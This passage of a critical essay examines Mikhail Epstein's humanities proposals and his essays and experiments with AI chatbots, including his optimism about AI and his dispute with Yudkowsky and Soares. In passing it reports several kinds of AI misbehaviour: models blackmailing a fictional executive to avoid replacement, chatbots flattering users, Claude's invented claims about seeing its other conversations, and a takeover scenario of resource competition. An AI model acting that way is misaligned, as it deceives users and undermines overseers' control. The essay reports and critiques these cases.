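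Epstein's model for a collection of this kind is arXiv, the server where physicists and mathematicians post papers before a journal accepts them. Grigori Perelman released his proof of the Poincaré conjecture there and never published it in a journal. Epstein argues that a philosopher with an equally important idea would have had no comparable way to reach readers. He blames peer review, which he thinks makes all articles read as if one person wrote them. He would let tenured professors publish without it and face their critics afterwards.

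This reform would free scholars with the most secure jobs from the filter but keep it for junior scholars, who may have just as many unconventional ideas. The comparison with Perelman also leaves out that mathematicians could then check his proof step by step, whereas readers of a humanities repository would have no agreed procedure for telling a good idea from a bad one.

The Durham Repository does not seem to have become the archive that Epstein wanted. In 2021 he still described building such an archive as a worthwhile experiment, and mentioned the Durham repository only in a note. It is unclear how many ideas it collected, or what happened to the centre after he left. An old Durham home page lists Epstein as co-director, which suggests that a colleague shared the work and could have continued it. He remained an honorary professor at Durham until 2018.

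By 2021 Epstein had expanded his proposals from a single centre to whole schools of humanistic invention, modelled on law and medical schools. He also outlined a curriculum called PILLAR, for philosophy, intellectual history, language, literature, art and religion, to complement STEM. Students would learn the six subjects together and use them to change culture.

One practice they might take up is "interlation", which means reading versions of a text in two languages side by side without treating either as a substitute for the other. A line in Joseph Brodsky's Russian poem "To Urania" means "Loneliness is a person squared", but his own English version has "Loneliness cubes a man at random". Someone who reads both languages can see both images and a relation between them that neither poem contains. Epstein expects automatic translation to make readers more aware of such mismatches. He had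 seen the same pattern in handwriting, where people begin to notice other aspects of the skill once a machine takes over its routine use.

### Critics and adopters

Dagnino found the 2012 book dense and highly stimulating, but it disconcerted her that Epstein challenges multiculturalism without mentioning postcolonialism. She also saw a risk of elitism in his enthusiasm for avant-gardes. In her most searching criticism, she asks whether people would have the same thoughts without bodies that sense and move, and thinks Epstein should have looked more closely at the prospect of losing the body.

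Humanology can address this question, since its handwriting example is about what the body contributes. But in the 2009 essay, practices like handwriting survive mainly as rarities, while the important abilities pass to machines. If thinking depends on the body as much as Dagnino suspects, those abilities would change in the transfer, and it would be harder to say that humanity lived on in the result.

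The coined terms are easier to assess, because Epstein has collected them in "projective" dictionaries, which propose words that people might use rather than record words already in use. He wrote 90 of the 165 entries in the first (2003), all 440 in *The Projective Dictionary of the Humanities* (2017) and 143 of the 200 in another (2020). The philosopher Grigorii Tulchinsky, who edited the 2003 and 2020 volumes with him, discusses the 2017 one in *Философия как проектирование новых смыслов* ("Philosophy as Design of New Meanings", 2019). Each entry has a definition, an etymology, an English equivalent and examples of use. Many of the terms are new, but Epstein also turns everyday words such as "wisdom" and "silence" into terms, and includes entries for prefixes, the English article "the" and the blank space between words.

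If an invention is something others can use, the fair test of these terms is whether others have used them. Tulchinsky names four that have entered scholarship in Russia and abroad: metarealism, transculture, videocracy (the power of visual images) and chronocide (the abolition of time in totalitarian and postmodern thought). He names nine more, including "culturonics" and "scriptorics", that only Epstein had used before the dictionary appeared. Tulchinsky is sympathetic to Epstein, and even if he left out some successes, four of 440 terms is a small share.

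Dagnino also based her 2015 book on transcultural writers partly on transculture, combining it with a related concept from the German philosopher Wolfgang Welsch, according to VoegelinView's review of the book, *Transcultural Writers and Novels in the Age of Global Mobility*. Her use of the term makes her a fairly sympathetic critic of Epstein.

The disciplines Epstein proposed have done worse than his terms. He acknowledged in 2021 that the techno-humanities and horrology had no specialists, journals or departments. He points out that some of the fields Francis Bacon proposed in the seventeenth century took centuries to become established, so the lack of followers after a decade or two is not decisive. But metarealism caught on quickly because it described poems that people were already reading and had no good name for. Scholars who study human beings among intelligent machines already call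 their field posthuman studies, and they have kept the name despite Epstein's dislike of it.

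## Experiments and essays on artificial intelligence since 2023

In 2009 Epstein argued that nobody could generalise about intelligence until thinking machines gave scholars a second kind to examine. Large language models, AI systems trained on vast amounts of text to continue and produce text, seemed to him to be that second kind. He began working with them at about the time he left his professorship at Emory. The biographical note to a dialogue he published in March 2024 dates that professorship to 1990–2023, which suggests that the university's faculty page was out of date.

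### A dialogue with a biologist

That dialogue, *Life, Artificial Intelligence and Evolution* (Epstein and Koonin, 2024), is an e-mail exchange from November 2023 to February 2024 between Epstein and Eugene Koonin, who leads an evolutionary genomics group at the US National Institutes of Health. In it, Epstein wrote that AI already outperformed human intelligence even in traditional strengths of the humanities such as philosophical imagination. He based this claim on several of his own experiments, which he called "not strictly scientific".

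Koonin thought highly of AI too. He saw no obvious limit to the complexity it could reach, and he expected consciousness and selfhood to emerge in it, since he regards both as only properties of neural networks. The two men disagreed mainly about terminology. Epstein wanted to call texts, ideas and works of art "living" because they develop, respond to their surroundings and surprise people, as organisms do. Koonin preferred to keep the word for systems that transform chemical energy. Unlike organisms, cultural phenomena have no metabolism or physical boundaries.

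Epstein replied that Koonin's own theory describes evolution as "learning", a word that dictionaries connect with study, experience and teaching. He asked why a philologist may not say that a novel lives if a biologist may say that the universe learns, and added that metaphors are never "innocent". Koonin answered that AI theorists had already stripped the word of its human associations, and that the theories of machine learning and adaptive evolution share a mathematical form. That shared form gives his metaphor some practical use, because a result about one process may apply to the other. Epstein's list of similarities between organisms and texts offers nothing comparable, though he is right that the everyday sense of "learning" can still mislead a reader.

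Koonin was also much more pessimistic than Epstein. When Epstein asked what the independent evolution of AI might mean for life on Earth, Koonin replied that the consequences were hard to predict but "likely, devastating". Epstein did not challenge this. But Koonin's answer shows that someone can rate AI's abilities as highly as Epstein does and still dread the results, so Epstein needed a separate argument for his optimism.

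### A fable and a missing scene

*Artificial Intelligence vs. Natural Stupidity* (2026), Epstein's essay in *The Montréal Review*, draws on two literary experiments. In the first, he asked GPT and the readers of his Facebook blog, at the same time, to add a third character to Ivan Krylov's 1808 fable about a carefree dragonfly and a hard-working ant. Most of the readers added a destroyer, such as an entomologist with a killing jar or a frog that swallows both insects. GPT proposed a bee, which works by making honey and also "dances" to tell other bees where the flowers are. It drew the moral that wisdom lies in combining work and creativity. Epstein concludes that the human mind inclines towards catastrophe, while AI, free of historical trauma, looks for ways to reconcile opposites.

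There are simpler explanations. People on Facebook write partly to amuse one another, and the frog is a good joke. Companies train chatbots to give helpful, agreeable answers, so a bee with an uplifting moral is roughly what one would expect. Potash (2026), in *An Anatomy of AI Criticism*, had Anthropic's model Claude write a book on how AI can improve human lives, and found "anodyne optimism" and a reliance on the rhetoric of corporate management. Epstein gives no count of the human answers. He could have tested his explanation by asking GPT for a bleak character and his readers for a hopeful one. If both had done so, the original result would reflect the setting more than the kind of mind. GPT did find a character that fits the fable neatly, which is some evidence against the view that such systems merely chatter.

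In the second experiment, Epstein asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write a scene missing from Dostoevsky's *The Idiot*, the last night Nastasya Filippovna spends with Rogozhin, who murders her. The model first wrote many pages analyzing Dostoevsky's style and then ten versions of the scene, each about two pages long and built on a different psychological motif from the novel. In one, Rogozhin tells Prince Myshkin that Nastasya Filippovna talked all night about Totsky, the guardian who had seduced her, and then begged Rogozhin to set her free when she saw him looking at a knife. The journal *Znamya* published the material in 2025 under the names of Mikhail Epstein and "Claude Sonetov".

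This design is better because it tests the analysis. Philologists seldom have a way to check that they have found the features of a style that matter. Epstein proposes having a new text written from the analysis, which should read like Dostoevsky if the analysis is sound. But Claude's training data almost certainly included the novel and a great deal of criticism of it, so Claude might have imitated Dostoevsky just as well without the analysis. Epstein could have tested this by requesting the scene with no analysis, or with a deliberately wrong one, and showing the results to readers who did not know which was which.

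Epstein judged the scenes himself instead, and doubts that any Russian author could reproduce the style so convincingly. His opinion has some value after more than fifty years of work on Russian literature, but he was also the co-author. The ten versions may be more useful as criticism than as proof of Claude's talent, because they set out rival motives for the murder that a scholar can check against the novel.

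### Claude's conference paper

On 9 November 2025 Epstein read out a paper by a later model, Claude Opus 4.1, at an online conference on AI organised by Evgeny Berkovich, a mathematician and historian of science. The paper describes digital consciousness in the first person. *Dubito Ergo Sum* (Epstein and Claude, 2026) contains the paper, a preface by Epstein, and the conversation of 29 July in which he invited Claude to take part. Epstein writes that Claude chose the topic and wrote every word "without the slightest prompts, suggestions, or corrections".

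The conversation Epstein prints makes this claim hard to accept as it stands. He tells Claude that the event is a philosophical conference about AI, gives the title of his own paper on how people and AI create together, and asks whether Claude has ever presented a paper in its own name. When Claude proposes its topic, it refers to "the context of our dialogue about consciousness", so the subject had already come up. All of these are suggestions, even if Epstein did not intend them that way.

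The conversation also ends before the paper exists. A language model writes only in response to input, so there must have been at least one later request that Epstein does not print. That request must have gone to a different model, because Anthropic released Opus 4.1 on 5 August, a week after the invitation. Even so, Epstein may well have left Claude's wording unchanged.

Claude might have settled on the same topic even with fewer cues. Daniil Aronson's *Аффективная динамика человеко-машинных диалогов* ("The Affective Dynamics of Human–Machine Dialogues", 2026) describes experiments in which people gave a model an open prompt such as "You have full freedom" and pasted its answer into a second window. Within a few exchanges, the models turned to self-awareness and the nature of being.

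Claude makes some easily checked claims in the paper, such as that it cannot count the words in its own text and can be wrong by a third. This fits how language models work, since they process text in fragments that often differ from words and keep no running tally. The opening is much less credible. Claude insists it is literally true that, at the same moment, it is also writing a love poem for someone in Osaka, working on a mathematical proof in Oxford and comforting a programmer in Detroit after a divorce. Many copies of a model do run at once, but no copy can see another's conversation, so Claude had no way of knowing about any of these.

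Its account of memory has a similar fault. Claude writes that a recent update gave it memory and that the echoes of all its conversations live within it. Chatbot memory is usually software that saves notes on a user's earlier chats, or searches those chats, and adds what it finds to the text the model reads. The model itself does not change between chats, and one user's notes are not added to another user's chats.

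Epstein gives an example of what such notes can do. He once asked Claude about the deadline for moving money between bank accounts, and it compared the deadline to Heidegger's "being-toward-death". He calls the comparison spontaneous, but also says that Claude knew his interests. Claude also writes that a year-old conversation about Kant may be "closer" than yesterday's chat about the weather. This image is fairly accurate, because a search that ranks old chats by meaning would produce that result.

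Researchers have tested how far models can report on their own workings. In October 2025 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic published a study that included Opus 4.1, the model that wrote the paper. He planted the pattern for a concept in the model's internal activity and asked whether it noticed an unusual thought. It detected and named the concept about one time in five. Some self-reports are therefore connected to what happens inside the model, but even this simple kind usually failed. Earlier that year Lindsey and colleagues had traced how a smaller Claude model adds two numbers. It worked out the approximate size of the sum and the exact last digit along separate paths, but when they asked how it had added the numbers, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

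Claude's more literary self-descriptions deserve at least as much caution. One in the paper describes a phrase crystallising from a storm of possible meanings. Writers have described inspiration in such terms for centuries, and Claude learned to write from their work. On another occasion, Epstein supplied the theme himself by asking Claude whether it envied human experience and longed for a body, and it answered with a poem about dreaming that it could weep.

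The paper's central argument revises Descartes to "I doubt, therefore I am." Claude argues that a philosophical zombie, a being that behaves exactly like a conscious person but has no inner experience, would not doubt its own memories. But such a being would also express doubts, so eloquent expressions of doubt cannot show that their author is conscious. Claude ends more cautiously, saying that it does not assert that it is conscious in the human sense. Epstein goes further in his preface, suggesting that AI may have an excess of consciousness, like a kinder version of Dostoevsky's Underground Man.

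### Artiphobia

Epstein's word for the fear and mistrust of AI as an alien mind is "artiphobia", which he considers a form of xenophobia. In the January 2026 essay he argues against it in four steps:

1. The wish to dominate comes from biological evolution, through millions of years of struggle for survival.
2. AI has no body, no passions and no such past.
3. It therefore has no wish to dominate anyone.
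4. People who expect AI to enslave them are projecting the worst traits of their own species onto it.

The second step is only partly true. AI has no ancestors that hunted or fought, but it learned from texts by people whose ancestors did. The physics teacher Leonid Ashkinazi, who borrowed the term for *Искусственный – это естественно, или против артифобии* ("Artificial Is Natural, or Against Artiphobia", 2025), replies that knowing a history affects a mind less than living through it, but he still sees a danger that AI could pick up a harmful psychology from someone who trains it. Koonin's comparison of machine learning with evolution raises another difficulty. Training is also a kind of selection, because it strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. It need not produce a love of power, but it can produce tendencies nobody intended.

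Epstein also writes that Einstein and Turing did not try to rule the world, whereas in Stalin and Hitler reason was merely the tool of a primate's ambition. He thinks people should picture AI as resembling Einstein, Kant or Goethe. But if reason can serve ambition, as he says it did in Stalin and Hitler, intelligence does not guarantee good aims.

Epstein had come close to saying so himself in *Intellect vs. Reason* (2025), where he separates Intellect, which finds the means to a fixed goal, from Reason, which grasps the whole and tolerates contradiction. Intellect, in his view, can serve opposite ideologies just as readily. An AI that had only Intellect would be as good or as bad as its goals. Epstein assumes that AI has Reason, and his main evidence that it prefers cooperation is the bee in the fable.

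### The dispute with Yudkowsky and Soares

Epstein's main opponents in the essay are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two American researchers who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superhuman AI would destroy humanity. He calls them prophets of artiphobia. He says they demand that AI be obedient, transparent and completely predictable, and he compares this to asking Mozart to write only scales.

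Yudkowsky and Soares point out that developers grow an AI system through training rather than design it part by part, so nobody chooses its final aims or can tell what they are. They compare this to evolution, which shaped people to seek out energy-rich food, yet people invented sweeteners with no calories. They argue that a superhuman system with equally unexpected aims would take the matter and energy that people depend on, and people would die as a side effect, even if the system had no lust for power. They want governments to stop anyone from building a superintelligence, even one meant to be obedient.

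Projection therefore does not answer them, since a system can compete for resources without craving to dominate. Ashkinazi, who shares Epstein's dislike of artiphobia, also locates the danger in shared resources, but he names only computing time, and the worst he expects is that programs will become too busy to serve people. Epstein contrasts geopolitics, the struggle for territory and materials, with "noopolitics", the exchange of ideas, which nobody loses by sharing. He hopes that AI will help humanity move from the first to the second. But AI itself runs on chips and electricity, which, like oil, are limited.

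Epstein could fairly object that the book's title is too certain, because nobody has yet seen a superhuman AI of the kind it describes. But he is just as certain in the other direction when he writes that AI is born with the golden rule "in its code", because the architecture of collective reason presupposes cooperation. Anthropic had already published evidence against this when his essay appeared. *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) reports tests of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, in which models from several companies blackmailed a fictional executive to avoid being replaced. The situations were contrived, so the tests reveal little about how often agents misbehave in ordinary use, and they do not show that any agent wanted power. They do show that an AI can act against the wishes of the people it works for, even without a predator's past.

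Epstein's confidence that AI will cooperate is also in tension with his own view that systems become less predictable as they become more intelligent. He quotes Dario Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic, on how little developers understand their own models. Amodei says in the same passage that people are right to be concerned about this, while Epstein takes this lack of understanding as a sign of AI's growing autonomy.

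Epstein's beliefs that AI is unpredictable and that it will be friendly are compatible if they concern different things. His main example of unpredictability is temperature, a setting that controls how readily a model chooses less likely words. The software divides the model's score for each possible next word by the temperature before converting the scores into probabilities. At a low temperature the model nearly always chooses the most likely word, so it may write "the cat sleeps", while at a higher one it may write "the cat plays chess". A higher temperature makes the wording harder to predict, but not necessarily the model's general conduct. Similarly, in another of Epstein's comparisons, an audience can't foresee a jazz musician's next phrase but can be fairly sure that the musician will keep to the theme. Epstein can therefore expect surprising ideas from a reliably friendly AI, but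 he needs evidence of its friendliness other than its creativity.

### Syntellect and Rozin's response

Epstein wants people and AI to form a "syntellect", a single system in which each strengthens the other. His techno-humanism has taken this form since chatbots arrived. He compares AI to the left hemisphere of the brain, conventionally associated with analysis and language, and human beings to the right, associated with images and emotion.

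The comparison does not fit his own findings. In his experiments AI wrote the poem and the Dostoevsky scenes, and in a lecture he described it as strongest in language, associations and figures of speech. If AI is also the better half at imagination, the human half needs a different role. He suggested a more promising one in July 2026, in an interview with Dmitry Brikman for the Israeli site NEWSru.co.il. He said that one of the best things to ask an AI is "refute me", so that the person can then refute the AI. He added that AI needs people even more than they need it. A month earlier he had written a column for Radio Svoboda about Claude's talents as a literary critic.

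The philosopher Vadim Rozin, of the Russian Academy of Sciences, heard the lecture and changed his mind about AI. He had considered it just another technology, no more mysterious than the internet. In *Искусственный интеллект как форма дружественного разума и соавтор в художественном творчестве?* ("Artificial Intelligence as a Form of Friendly Mind and a Co-author in Art?", 2026), he accepts that it is a different kind of mind and surpasses people even in literature and philosophical imagination. Some of his evidence is weak, because chatbots often flatter their users. He asked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek to comment on his account of writing a birthday poem for his wife, and it praised the account as a brilliant illustration of his theory of creativity.

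Rozin's reservations are more persuasive than his praise. He asks how AI can surpass human intelligence when it is the product of generations of philosophers, scientists and engineers. In his view, it outdoes a person working without it, but not a person backed by the whole history of its development. AI could still be superior in the ordinary sense, since a chess program can beat everyone who built it, but Rozin's argument weakens Epstein's case for trust. If people make AI, its character will depend partly on what they make it for, and Rozin doubts that a network for guiding military drones is friendly to people in the drones' path.

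He also points out that states, military departments and corporations decide which systems to develop, while humanists like Epstein have no say. He therefore calls it an illusion to hope that AI will resolve the crisis of civilisation. Epstein has nearly the same hope, presenting AI as the force that can save humanity from its "geopolitical madness", but he does not explain how it would do so while the governments engaged in geopolitics are commissioning it for war.
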